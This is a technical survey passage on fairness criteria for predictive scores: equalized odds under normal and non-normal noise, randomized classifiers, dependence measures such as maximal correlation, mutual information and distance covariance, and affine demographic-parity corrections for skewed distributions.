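The condition $s = wLk$ makes two effects of the attribute cancel. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) uses a loan example to show what this cancellation means for individuals. An applicant's credit rating $X$ is normally distributed within each racial group, with mean $\mu_A$. Repayment is $Y = \beta X$ plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, so race affects repayment only through the rating.

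The most accurate prediction, $\beta X$, violates equalized odds. Among people who repay the same amount, those from the group with the higher average rating tend to have higher ratings and worse luck. To remove this difference, the score has to subtract part of the group's average:

$$R = \beta\,\frac{X-(1-\rho)\mu_A}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variance in repayment within a group that the rating explains.

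Suppose that $\beta = 1$, that ratings and noise both have variance 1 within groups, and that two equally large groups have average ratings of 0 and 2. Then $\rho = 0.5$ and the fair score is $R = 2X - \mu_A$. An applicant with a rating of 1 has an expected repayment of 1 in either group, but the fair score is 2 in the lower-rated group and 0 in the other. Baer and colleagues call $R$ the optimal linear prediction, but shrinking it towards the overall mean preserves equalized odds and lowers the mean squared error from 2 to 1.2. The two scores are then 1.6 and 0.4.

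Race affects the score both directly and through the rating, and the two effects cancel among people with the same outcome. Baer and colleagues note that exact cancellation is unusual unless someone constructs it. It is also sensitive to errors in $\rho$. If a lender estimates $\rho$ as 0.6 instead of 0.5, the groups' average scores differ by 0.28 standard deviations at every level of repayment.

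Normality within groups isn't sufficient if the ratings vary more in one group than in the other. Suppose the variance of the rating is 1 in the first group and 4 in the second. At any given repayment, the scores then have a variance of 2 in the first group and 1.25 in the second. Giving each group its own slope doesn't help, because the slopes that equalize the averages leave the spreads unequal. Baer and colleagues therefore add random noise with variance 0.75 to the scores of the second group, where the rating is more informative. (Their printed variance of the rating given repayment lacks a factor of $1/\beta^2$, but their formula for the score is correct.)

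Baer and colleagues take this as an argument against equalized odds itself. They say the criterion is natural when the features are consequences of the outcome, such as a programmer's visits to a programming website. But features usually precede the outcome, which then contains noise that no predictor could have known. They suggest comparing people with the same expected outcome instead, though they acknowledge that the expected outcome is generally unknown in practice.

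### Why both noise terms must be normal

Tang and Zhang's first theorem covers the linear model above under these conditions:

- The feature affects the outcome ($c \neq 0$), and the attribute and the outcome are dependent ($k \neq 0$).
- $E_X$ and $E$ have densities that are positive on the whole real line.
- The logarithms of these densities are three times differentiable.
- At most one of $E_X$ and $E$ is normal.

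Every linear score with a nonzero weight on $X$ then depends on $A$ given $Y$. The condition $k \neq 0$ is needed because, if the outcome did not depend on the attribute, $E_X$ alone would be a fair score for any noise distribution.

The proof writes the joint density of attribute, score and outcome in terms of the noise. With $h = k - cs/w$, and with $f_A$, $f_X$ and $f_E$ for the log-densities of $A$, $E_X$ and $E$, the joint log-density is, up to a constant,

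$$f_A(a) + f_X\!\left(\frac{r-sa}{w}\right) + f_E\!\left(y-ha-\frac{c}{w}\,r\right).$$

If $R$ and $A$ are independent given $Y$, this splits into a function of $a$ and $y$ plus a function of $r$ and $y$. Its mixed derivative in $a$ and $r$ is then zero:

$$\frac{hc}{w}\,f_E''\!\left(y-ha-\frac{c}{w}\,r\right) = \frac{s}{w^2}\,f_X''\!\left(\frac{r-sa}{w}\right).$$

The right-hand side does not contain $y$, so the left-hand side cannot change with $y$. Unless $h = 0$, $f_E''$ must therefore be constant. The log-density of $E$ is then quadratic, so $E$ is normal. The same equation then makes $f_X''$ constant, so $E_X$ is normal too. The case $h = 0$ is impossible because it would require $s = 0$, and $h$ would then equal $k$, which is not zero.

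A classical result leads to the same conclusion. Replacing $a$ by $(y-T)/k$ turns the score into

$$R = \frac{s}{k}\,y + w\left(E_X - \frac{s}{wk}\,T\right).$$

If $A$ varies continuously, people with the same outcome can have many different values of $T$, so equalized odds requires the bracketed term to be independent of $T$. $T$ and the bracketed term are both weighted sums of the independent variables $E_X$ and $E$. In 1953, Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich each proved that if two such sums are independent and none of the weights is zero, all the variables in them are normal. *On Heyde's theorem for locally compact Abelian groups* (2020) states the theorem formally. If one of the weights is zero, independence would require one of the noise terms to be constant.

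Tang and Zhang's smoothness and full-support conditions exclude bounded noise, such as uniform noise, and noise whose density has a kink, such as Laplace noise. The argument using the Darmois–Skitovich theorem covers both, but it requires $A$ to have a positive density on some interval and $T$ to have a positive density on a single interval. Neither argument covers discrete data, such as claims with a spike at zero.

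Both arguments also vary $A$ continuously, so they do not apply directly to group labels. For two groups, repeating Tang and Zhang's calculation with differences instead of derivatives leaves one exception, in which each noise density is a normal density multiplied by a periodic function whose period matches the shift between the groups. Real noise is unlikely to have that form, so in practice smooth non-normal noise rules out exact equalized odds for two groups as well.

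### Nonlinear and randomized scores

Tang and Zhang's second theorem concerns any deterministic score $f(A,X)$ for a continuous outcome. It assumes that $A$ and $Y$ are dependent but can occur in every combination, that $A$ does not determine $Y$, and that $X$ and $Y$ are dependent. Equalized odds then holds if and only if

$$Q(a,y,r) = \int \delta\big(r-f(a,x)\big)\,p(x \mid a,y)\,dx$$

is the same for every $a$. The delta function $\delta$ picks out the feature values that lead to the score $r$, so $Q$ is the density of the score among people with attribute $a$ and outcome $y$.

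This is the definition of equalized odds, rewritten in terms of $f$. If $X$ is independent of $A$ given $Y$, any function of $X$ alone satisfies it. Otherwise, Tang and Zhang argue, $f$ can satisfy it only by coincidentally matching the distribution of the features. Their argument makes it plausible that nonlinear scores violate equalized odds, but doesn't prove it.

One of their examples with a yes/no outcome shows how randomization can help. Attribute, feature and outcome are all 0 or 1, and the feature equals 1 for the following shares of people:

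| | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 40% | 60% |
| Group 1 | 70% | 20% |

Within each group, a deterministic rule can only predict 0 for everyone, predict 1 for everyone, copy the feature or reverse it. The two groups have the same error rates only if the rule makes the same prediction for everyone in both groups. A randomized rule can also equalize the error rates by copying the feature in group 0 and, in group 1, predicting 1 with probability 0.68 when the feature is 0 and 0.28 when it is 1. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. With the group sizes in the example, this rule is right for 60% of people, compared with 70% for the best rule without a fairness constraint.

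For numerical outcomes, Tang and Zhang's third theorem states that a randomized score can always satisfy equalized odds without ignoring both $A$ and $X$. It assumes that $A$, $X$ and $Y$ are continuous, that $Y$ depends on $A$ and on $X$, and that $Y$ still depends on $X$ given $A$.

As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose age $A$ and salary $Y$ are correlated normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only feature is $X = (Y-A)^2$ plus independent normal noise. This example satisfies all the theorem's conditions. At a given age $a$, the distribution of any score depends on salary $y$ only through the distance between $y$ and $a$. For any two salaries, there is an age halfway between them, so a score that satisfies equalized odds must have the same distribution at both salaries. The score therefore carries no information about salary. Because the noise in $X$ is normal,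 one can also show that the score must ignore both age and $X$.

The proof has a gap where it splits a function into two parts, doubles each, and assumes that both stay within a compact set of functions. Even where the theorem's conclusion holds, it guarantees only that the score depends on the inputs, not that the score predicts the outcome well.

### Simulations with uniform and Laplace noise

Tang and Zhang compare deterministic and randomized neural networks on data from their linear model. The randomized network takes a fresh standard normal draw as an extra input. The fair networks minimise squared error plus a penalty for dependence between score and attribute given the outcome. Tang and Zhang then run a statistical test for remaining dependence, where a p-value above 0.05 means there is no clear evidence of any. They run each setting ten times.

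| Noise | Score | Mean squared error | Runs with p-value above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No fairness penalty | 0.003 | 0 of 10 |
| Uniform | Deterministic, fair | 0.059 | 1 of 10 |
| Uniform | Randomized, fair | 0.058 | 8 of 10 |
| Laplace | No fairness penalty | 0.004 | 0 of 10 |
| Laplace | Deterministic, fair | 0.061 | 0 of 10 |
| Laplace | Randomized, fair | 0.061 | 9 of 10 |

The randomized networks pass the test far more often, at nearly the same error, but passing does not prove equalized odds. In a related simulation with 200 training records, the randomized network's p-values were spread between 0 and 1 only when the test sample was not too large compared with the training sample. This suggests that a small dependence remained, which larger test samples revealed.

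The errors in the table don't give a reliable estimate of how much equalized odds increases the error under this model. With the stated parameters, the noise $E$ has a variance of about 0.008 in the uniform case and 0.195 in the Laplace case. No score can have an expected error below this variance on new data, but the unpenalized networks' errors are 0.003 and 0.004. Tang and Zhang may have rescaled the data.

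They also compare the two approaches on data about crime in American communities, where the protected attribute is the African-American share of the population. Over 20 random splits of the data, randomization raised the p-values of the neural network but did not clearly raise those of the linear model. In the linear model, the random input only adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score. If a score depends on the attribute given the outcome, adding such normal noise makes the dependence harder to detect but cannot remove it. Removing it requires noise that varies with the attribute or the features, as in the loan example.

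### Objections to randomizing

Randomization can give two people with identical records different predictions, a source of what *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) calls natural resistance. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) notes that even the same person may get different results on repeated runs.

Tang and Zhang describe how a bank's customers could exploit randomized decisions. Suppose the bank approves every loan above an upper credit score, rejects every loan below a lower one and tosses a coin in between. A customer in the middle can ask the bank to run the model again until it approves the loan. The lower score then becomes the only threshold, and equalized odds generally fails. The bank could prevent this by drawing one random number per customer and keeping it, but that would not answer their broader concern that equalized odds describes groups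 and does not capture what happens to individuals. They recommend working on more fine-grained criteria for high-stakes decisions.

Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) object in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* that randomization discards information the organisation already has and makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other. They propose collecting more information about people who are harder to classify, which can give substantially lower error rates than randomizing on four real datasets. This is only possible if such information exists and the organisation can afford to collect it.

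*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends randomization in some settings as a way to reduce systemic exclusion, but considers it inappropriate in criminal justice. Its argument is about who receives a limited good, so it gives little support for adding noise to a salary recommendation or an insurance premium.

Randomization also works only if the random draw stays hidden. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) treats the draw as part of the output. The violation of equalized odds is then the average violation of the deterministic predictors in the mixture, so it is zero only if practically all of them satisfy equalized odds. In the yes/no example above, an auditor who saw the draws would find different error rates in the two groups for each value of the draw.

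### What the covariance rule still guarantees

On non-normal data, an organisation can still compute the linear score that satisfies equalized correlations. Suppose $E_X$ and $E$ are both uniform between $-10{,}000$ and $10{,}000$, $c = 1$, and average salaries are 50,000 in one group and 60,000 in the other. Then $L = 0.5$, and one score that follows the covariance rule adds $E_X$ to 50,000 in the first group and to 55,000 in the second.

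Among people who earn 60,000, the average recommendation is 55,000 in both groups, but the recommendations range from 50,000 to 60,000 in the first group and from 45,000 to 65,000 in the second. A quarter of the second group get less than 50,000, while nobody in the first group does. The group averages agree at every salary in this example. Even the averages can differ if the two noise terms have differently shaped distributions. When skill is normal and the outcome noise has heavy tails, a very high salary usually reflects luck, so the average of $E_X$ flattens out as $T$ grows instead of following a straight line.

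Tang and Zhang apply the covariance rule to simulated data with Laplace and uniform noise, and their plots show that score and attribute are dependent within a narrow range of outcomes. They find the same with normal noise when the variables are related nonlinearly and a neural network makes the predictions. So even with normal noise, the rule works only if the linear model is also correct.

The size of the remaining dependence on a given dataset is still unknown. Tang and Zhang prove that it isn't zero but give no lower bound, and it may be negligible when the noise is close to normal. Covariance cannot measure it, because the rule sets the relevant covariance to zero. An organisation that uses the rule on skewed salaries or claims therefore equalizes correlations but leaves an unknown amount of dependence. Measuring that dependence requires a quantity that also responds to differences in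 spread and shape, such as conditional mutual information, which Xu estimates for discrete outcomes and *FairReweighing* (2025) estimates for continuous attributes.

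## Measuring dependence when correlation is not enough

Zero correlation guarantees independence when the score and the attribute are jointly normal, and otherwise only in special cases, such as two yes/no variables. Maximal correlation, mutual information and distance covariance are zero only under independence. For normal data, maximal correlation and mutual information are simple functions of ordinary correlation. Researchers have to estimate all three measures on real data, and two estimates for the same predictor can differ by a factor of four.

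### Maximal correlation

The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation is the largest correlation that can be reached by transforming both variables:

$$\mathrm{HGR}(R,A) = \sup_{f,g}\ \rho\big(f(R),\,g(A)\big),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are any functions that give a finite, positive variance. It runs from 0 to 1. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, proposed it for extending fairness measures to continuous attributes such as age.

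In the earlier example, where the attribute $A$ is standard normal and the score is $R = A^2$, the covariance is zero but HGR is 1, because squaring the attribute gives the score exactly.

For two groups, the best transformation of the score is the probability of belonging to group 1 given the score. $\mathrm{HGR}^2$ is the share of the variance in the group label that the score explains. *Rényi Fair Inference* (Baharlouei, Nouiehed and colleagues, 2019) proves an equivalent formula for scores with finitely many values. The earlier example had two groups with the same average salary and standard deviations of 5,000 and 15,000. The correlation there is 0, but HGR is 0.56 if the groups are equally large.

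HGR also limits the gap at any decision threshold. If a share $p$ of people are in one group and a share $q$ of the population scores above the threshold, the two groups' shares above it differ by at most

$$\mathrm{HGR}\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

When the groups are equal in size, an HGR of 0.05 therefore limits the gap to 5 percentage points. Splitting a continuous attribute at its median gives the same bound.

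Like the KS distance, HGR does not depend on the scale of the scores, a limitation that *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (2023) points out. If an employer shrank all recommended salaries towards the overall average until a pay gap of 10,000 became 100, HGR would stay the same, but the Wasserstein-2 distance would fall by 99%.

### Why transformations don't help for normal pairs

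Let $U$ and $V$ be jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. The normalised Hermite polynomials $h_1(u) = u$, $h_2(u) = (u^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and so on each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated when applied to the same variable. The covariance of $h_j(U)$ and $h_k(V)$ is $r^k$ if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise.

Any transformations with mean 0 and variance 1 are combinations $f = \sum_k a_kh_k$ and $g = \sum_k b_kh_k$, with $\sum a_k^2 = \sum b_k^2 = 1$. Hence

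$$\rho\big(f(U),g(V)\big) = \sum_{k\ge1} a_kb_k\,r^k \;\le\; |r|\sum_{k\ge1}|a_kb_k| \;\le\; |r|.$$

Leaving $U$ unchanged and flipping the sign of $V$ if $r$ is negative attains this bound, so $\mathrm{HGR} = |r|$.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a normal variable is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\mathrm{Var}(U))$. Learning $V$ multiplies the variance of $U$ by $1-r^2$, so

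$$I(U;V) = -\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2).$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.144, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.005.

For other distributions the two measures can rank scores differently, because HGR uses only the best pair of transformations. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, quote the result that mutual information between weakly dependent discrete variables is about half the sum of all the squared maximal correlations. The first of these correlations is the largest, the second is the largest among transformations uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. For a normal pair the correlations are $|r|, r^2, |r|^3$ and so on, and their squares sum to $r^2/(1-r^2)$.

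This sum is the $\chi^2$ divergence, which Mary and colleagues use as an upper bound on $\mathrm{HGR}^2$ because it is easier to compute. With two groups the sum has only one term, so the bound is exact.

### Estimating maximal correlation

For discrete variables, HGR is the second-largest singular value of the table with entries $P(a,b)/\sqrt{P(a)P(b)}$. HGR is harder to estimate for numerical scores. If every score in a sample is different, one can choose $f$ so that $f(r_i) = a_i$ for each person, which gives a sample HGR of 1 even for unrelated variables. Every practical estimator therefore has to restrict the transformations or smooth the data.

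Mary and colleagues estimate smooth densities and compute the $\chi^2$ bound on a grid. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) instead trains two neural networks as $f$ and $g$. The randomized dependence coefficient uses random sine waves.

Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, object that the neural and random estimators can produce different results on repeated runs, which they consider a serious drawback in legal or ethical settings. Their polynomial estimator produces the same result every time and lets the user choose the degree. On three benchmark datasets, polynomials of about degree 3 captured most of the correlation that higher-degree ones did. Cubes are sensitive to extreme values, though, so a few very large insurance claims could determine the result. Converting claims to ranks first would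 reduce this problem without changing the true HGR.

Many fair-learning methods use a simpler check, in which a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the attribute from the score. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) shows that this check can miss dependence when the attribute is continuous. Under squared loss, the best adversary predicts the average attribute value at each score. In the example with $R = A^2$, positive and negative values of the attribute cancel, so this average is the same at every score and the adversary does not detect the dependence.

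Grari and colleagues also prove that the neural HGR estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows, if the networks are chosen suitably. They give no convergence rate, so the result doesn't show how large a sample is needed.

### Experiments with continuous attributes

In a simulation by Grari and colleagues, one feature depends on the sine of a standard normal attribute. Their HGR penalty lowered the estimated HGR between prediction and attribute from 0.30 to 0.04, and accuracy fell from 79% to 68%. But the attribute and its sine have a correlation of 0.92, so a covariance penalty might also have removed much of the dependence.

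Grari and colleagues then tested several methods on three real datasets with continuous attributes and outcomes, using five random splits and tuning the methods to roughly similar errors. They did not include a plain correlation penalty, and the closest substitute is an adversary that predicts the attribute, since it also detects only part of the dependence. The table shows results for two of the datasets, with HGR estimated by neural networks and by smoothed densities. The adversary and the neural HGR penalty both act on the network's internal representation of the data.

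| Method | Census: error | Census: HGR (neural / density) | Crime: error | Crime: HGR (neural / density) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 0.274 | 0.212 / 0.181 | 0.384 | 0.732 / 0.525 |
| Adversary predicts the attribute | 0.552 | 0.100 / 0.138 | 0.836 | 0.384 / 0.170 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.537 | 0.058 / 0.048 | 0.782 | 0.395 / 0.110 |
| Density-based HGR penalty | 0.541 | 0.075 / 0.061 | 0.778 | 0.371 / 0.115 |
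| Neural HGR penalty | 0.523 | 0.054 / 0.044 | 0.783 | 0.369 / 0.087 |

On the census data, the neural HGR penalty had a slightly lower error than the adversary and left less dependence, about half as much by the neural estimate and a third as much by the density estimate. Its advantage over the mutual-information penalty was much smaller than the variation between runs. Every fair method roughly doubled the error on the first two datasets. On the third, which covers motor insurance, the neural HGR penalty reduced the neural estimate of dependence from 0.201 to 0.070, while the error rose only from 0.945 to 0.962.

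The crime results depend heavily on the estimator. For the neural HGR penalty, the remaining HGR is 0.369 by the neural estimate, 0.173 by the randomized dependence coefficient and 0.087 by the density estimate. The estimated mutual information is 0.011, which would correspond to a correlation of 0.15 if the data were normal. Another method has the lowest neural estimate of all, 0.312, but the highest density estimate among the fair methods, 0.290.

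Sampling error may explain part of this. The crime dataset has 1,994 communities, so each test set contains about 400. When two variables are independent, the best-fitting cubic function of one typically has a correlation of about 0.09 with the other in a sample of 400, and the best combination of 20 transformations reaches about 0.22. A flexible estimator fitted to the test data can therefore produce a considerable dependence estimate even when the variables are independent.

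Lee and colleagues found a similar problem on the same crime data, with the share of Black residents as the attribute. They used Soft-HGR as their penalty, an approximation of HGR that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It can use several pairs of transformations and relaxes the requirement that they be uncorrelated. For equalized odds, Soft-HGR did no better than the $\chi^2$ penalty when the remaining dependence was measured by HGR, but modestly better when it was measured by mutual information. Soft-HGR also ran about five times faster. The test set had only 200 communities, so the modest difference is weak evidence that either penalty is better.

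They also tried correcting an already trained network using only ten communities with recorded attributes and five training steps. Soft-HGR did better than the $\chi^2$ penalty by both measures. This result is useful where law or ethics limits the collection of protected attributes, although ten records are too few to learn much about the shape of a dependence.

### Mutual information from a classifier

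Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, turn the estimation of mutual information into a classification problem. They train a classifier to guess a person's group from the score. If $\rho(a \mid r)$ is the probability it gives to group $a$ at score $r$, and $n_a$ of the $n$ people belong to that group, the estimate is

$$\hat I(R;A) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\frac{\rho(a_i \mid r_i)}{n_{a_i}/n}.$$

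The measure is positive if the score predicts group membership better than group sizes alone do. For equalized odds, it compares a classifier that predicts group membership from both score and outcome with one that uses only the outcome.

The classifier must be refitted every time the predictor changes during training. Steinberg and colleagues therefore fit it by least squares, which has an explicit solution, using either a linear or a quadratic function of the inputs. They then adjust the resulting probabilities to be positive and sum to 1.

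The choice of function brings back many of the restrictions that the general measure was supposed to avoid. In the linear version, the fitted slope for a two-group attribute is zero whenever score and group are uncorrelated. The estimated mutual information is then also zero, apart from small smoothing terms, so this version cannot distinguish weak parity from full demographic parity. The quadratic version can detect differences in spread. If scores are normal within each group, the log-odds of group membership are exactly quadratic in the score, so a quadratic logistic classifier would be correct, and the least-squares version approximates it. Both may be inaccurate when the groups differ in skewness or in their tails.

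Steinberg and colleagues compared the linear and quadratic penalties on two real datasets, with race as a yes/no attribute. Their comparison comes closest to directly testing a covariance-type penalty against a more general one. On the crime data, the linear version performed poorly, which they attribute to the linear classifier's limited capacity. The quadratic version was among the most efficient at reducing unfairness for a given loss of accuracy. On law school data, where the task was to predict grades for 5,000 students, the linear version was mostly sufficient.

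The estimates were checked in 100 simulated scenarios with known mutual information. The fast approximation was reasonably accurate, but less so than the slower alternatives, a logistic classifier with many random features and a nearest-neighbour estimator. In every scenario, though, outcome and score were jointly normal within each group. The quadratic classifier suits such data well, and the simulations do not show how the approximation performs for skewed scores.

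### Distance covariance and fair representations

Distance covariance asks whether people who are far apart in the attribute also tend to be far apart in the score. If $(R,A)$, $(R',A')$ and $(R'',A'')$ belong to three people drawn at random, it is

$$E|R-R'||A-A'| + E|R-R'|\,E|A-A'| - 2E|R-R'||A-A''|.$$

It needs no classifier, and the attribute can be continuous. But because it uses distances in the original units, a few very large incomes or claims can dominate the estimate.

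Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, use it to learn a representation, a short list of numbers computed from the features that keeps information about the outcome but not about the attribute. They first solve a case with independent standard normal features exactly. The outcome is any function of $P^\top X$ plus noise, the attribute is any function of $Q^\top X$ plus noise, and the columns of $P$ and of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The fair representation is $W^\top X$ with

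$$W = (I-QQ^\top)P,$$

which removes from the outcome directions everything that lies along the attribute directions. For example, if $P = (1,0)$ and $Q = (0.6,0.8)$, then $W = (0.64,-0.48)$ and the representation keeps 64% of the original variance.

$W^\top X$ and $Q^\top X$ are jointly normal with zero covariance, so they are independent. $W^\top X$ is therefore independent of the attribute, even if the attribute is a yes/no label or a very nonlinear function of the features. Normality of the features alone is enough here for a covariance calculation to remove all dependence.

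With non-Gaussian features, the same projection can remove correlation without removing dependence. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent coin flips worth $-1$ or $1$. If the outcome depends on $X_1$ and the attribute on $X_1-X_2$, the projection returns $(X_1+X_2)/2$. This is uncorrelated with $X_1-X_2$ but not independent of it, because $X_1-X_2$ must be zero whenever $X_1+X_2$ is nonzero.

For general data, Zhou and colleagues train a neural network to produce a representation, increasing its distance covariance with the outcome and reducing its distance covariance with the attribute. A further penalty pushes the representation's own distribution towards a standard normal. This does not make the representation and the attribute jointly normal, so the distance-covariance penalty is still necessary.

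The paper's convergence theorem assumes features between 0 and 1, so it does not cover the paper's own example with normally distributed features. The bound on the excess value of the training objective falls like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$, where $n$ is the sample size, $p$ is the number of features and $\beta$ is the smoothness of the target. With 50 features and $\beta=2$, halving the bound takes about 134 million times as much data.

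All the real-data tests of the distance covariance penalty are classification problems. On income data with gender as the attribute, and on health data with age in eight bands, the method gave better trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity than three other representation methods. A third test predicted professions from about 393,000 online biographies. An unconstrained network had an accuracy of 81.1% and a typical gap of 16.3 percentage points between men's and women's true positive rates. With the penalty, accuracy was 80.4% and the gap was 12.7 points. A linear method that repeatedly removes directions predictive of gender reduced the gap to 7.9 points, but its accuracy was 74.3%. These results show that distance covariance is workable as a penalty, but they are not evidence about skewed numerical outcomes.

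*Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (Störck, Hinder and Hammer, 2025) extends that kind of linear removal to nonlinear functions of the features and to continuous attributes. It reports results competitive with or better than those of other recent methods on several datasets. However, each step removes a direction that predicts the attribute itself. Once no such direction remains, the scores are uncorrelated with the attribute on the training data but not necessarily independent of it. For example, a score equal to squared age could remain. The method accepts several protected attributes at once, so one remedy would be to add squared age as a second attribute.

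*Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) keeps HGR as the objective, transforming the training data to reduce it between predictions and the attribute. It reports a better balance of accuracy and fairness for three kinds of regression model that others might train on the transformed data. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares its penalty with HGR, mutual information and distance covariance, but the comparison uses income data with gender as the attribute, so it doesn't test continuous attributes.

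### Why an estimate of zero is not proof

On average over new data, a classifier-based estimate of mutual information is no higher than the true value, because an imperfect classifier can only understate the dependence. An estimate of zero may therefore mean that the score is fair or that the classifier is weak, and Steinberg and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which using cross-validation. In their simulation of a fair score with 1,000 records, the normalised estimates were between $-0.003$ and $-0.006$, although true mutual information cannot be negative.

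Restricting $f$ and $g$ can make an HGR estimate too low, and fitting them too closely to a small sample can make it too high. Grari and colleagues say that none of the fairness measures they use is fully reliable, so they also compare average predictions across 50 bands of the attribute. This comparison is easier to understand, but it tests only for weak parity.

The general measures also require more tuning than a covariance. The user must choose network sizes, polynomial degrees or the amount of smoothing, and each choice affects which dependence the estimate can detect. *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* (2022) uses a kernel measure that handles several attributes of different types, and sets the smoothing by the median distance between records. Exact computation takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size, so the method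 uses approximations for larger datasets.

No finite sample can rule out every form of dependence. Suppose a system rounds salaries to an even number of cents in one group and an odd number in the other. HGR is 1 because the last digit identifies the group. A smooth estimator would detect almost no dependence. This would be a wrong estimate of HGR, but the error is harmless in practice because the rounding changes nobody's salary by more than a cent.

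For group labels, an auditor can instead show that the KS distance is small. With 10,000 new records per group, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true distance exceeds the observed one by at most 0.03. This follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which holds for any distribution. If the attribute is continuous, the auditor would first have to divide it into bands, and differences within a band would remain unchecked.

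## What skew and heavy tails do to the formulas

The affine correction gives every group's scores the same mean and standard deviation. This produces demographic parity if the groups' distributions have the same shape, even if that shape is skewed or heavy-tailed. It does not produce parity when one group's scores are more skewed or heavier-tailed than another's.

### A common shape is enough

Suppose that the scores in all groups come from one location-scale family. Then a single quantile function $q$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, describes every group:

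$$Q_a(u) = m_a + \sigma_a\,q(u), \qquad \bar Q(u) = \bar m + \bar\sigma\,q(u).$$

A person at rank $u$ in group $a$ has the score $\eta = m_a + \sigma_a q(u)$, so $q(u) = (\eta - m_a)/\sigma_a$. Inserting this into $\bar Q$ gives

$$R_{DP} = \bar m + \bar\sigma\;\frac{\eta-m_a}{\sigma_a},$$

which is the affine correction. The earlier derivation for normal scores is the special case $q = \Phi^{-1}$. The price is still $\mathrm{Var}(m_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\sigma_A)$, because that calculation used only the mean and variance of $q$.

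The same result holds in optimal transport theory for outcomes with several components. *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space* (2015) extends the Gaussian formulas to such families, and *Wide Consensus for Parallelized Inference* (2015) proves that the barycentre of distributions in one family stays in that family. Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, apply this to fairness and add the converse, that no affine correction can give two groups the same distribution if their shapes differ, because stretching and shifting a distribution never takes it out of its family.

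Lognormal scores illustrate both cases. The logarithm of the score is normal in each group, and its standard deviation is called the log-spread here. If both groups have the same log-spread, one group's scores are distributed as a constant multiple of the other's. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is then the same in both groups, so the affine correction simplifies to $R_{DP} = \eta\,\bar m/m_a$. For two groups of equal size with median salaries of 20,000 and 45,000, the correction multiplies every score by 1.625 in the first group and by 0.722 in the second. Both medians become 32,500, and demographic parity holds exactly, however skewed the salaries are.

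With log-spreads of 0.5 and 1.0, both groups are skewed to the right, but the second much more so, with a skewness of 6.2 against 1.8. After the affine correction the KS distance is still 0.23, and the largest gap is at the bottom of the scale. Nobody in the second group scores more than 0.76 standard deviations below the common mean, while 21% of the first group do. A few very high scores account for much of the second group's standard deviation, and most of the group lies in a narrow range just below the mean.

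### Equal means and spreads, different distributions

The two-moment formula can give an unfairness of zero even when the groups' score distributions differ. Suppose one group's scores follow $N(0,1)$ and the other's follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, shifted down by 1. Both groups then have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the affine correction leaves every score unchanged.

| Groups after the affine correction | KS distance | More than 1 SD below the mean | More than 2 SD above | More than 3 SD above |
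|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal / shifted exponential | 0.16 | 15.9% / 0% | 2.3% / 5.0% | 0.13% / 1.8% |
| Lognormal, log-spread 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.23 | 10.2% / 0% | 4.4% / 3.7% | 1.5% / 1.8% |

If the score is a predicted health risk and a hospital monitors everyone who scores above 3, it selects people from the exponential group almost 14 times as often as people from the normal group.

Writing out the squared Wasserstein distance shows what the two-moment formula omits. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two groups' matching quantiles. Then

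$$W_2^2 = (m_0-m_1)^2 + (\sigma_0-\sigma_1)^2 + 2\sigma_0\sigma_1(1-\rho).$$

The last term measures the difference in shape. It is never negative and is zero only if the groups belong to one location-scale family, so the two-moment formula is otherwise only a lower bound, as *On clustering uncertain and structured data with Wasserstein barycenters* (2019) also notes. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.90, so the groups are 0.44 standard deviations apart. With equal group sizes, the true unfairness $U$ is 0.048 instead of zero.

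Tierny and colleagues prove that their corrected score has zero unfairness by showing that its mean and standard deviation are the same in every group. This is sufficient if the features are normal, as they assume. Without that assumption, the proof shows only that two of the three terms are zero.

Xu and Strohmer defend matching only means and covariances. They prove that the affine correction achieves this match with the least error, even for outcomes with several components. They compare it to linear regression, which is often preferred to more flexible models for its simplicity and robustness, and argue that attempts to equalize higher moments are extremely vulnerable to noise in the data. They also say that methods that use only means and covariances, such as principal component analysis and K-means clustering, could not detect the protected attribute in the corrected data. This is true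 of principal component analysis but not of K-means. In the example above, K-means with two clusters would cut the normal group in half but separate the top 20% of the exponential group from the rest.

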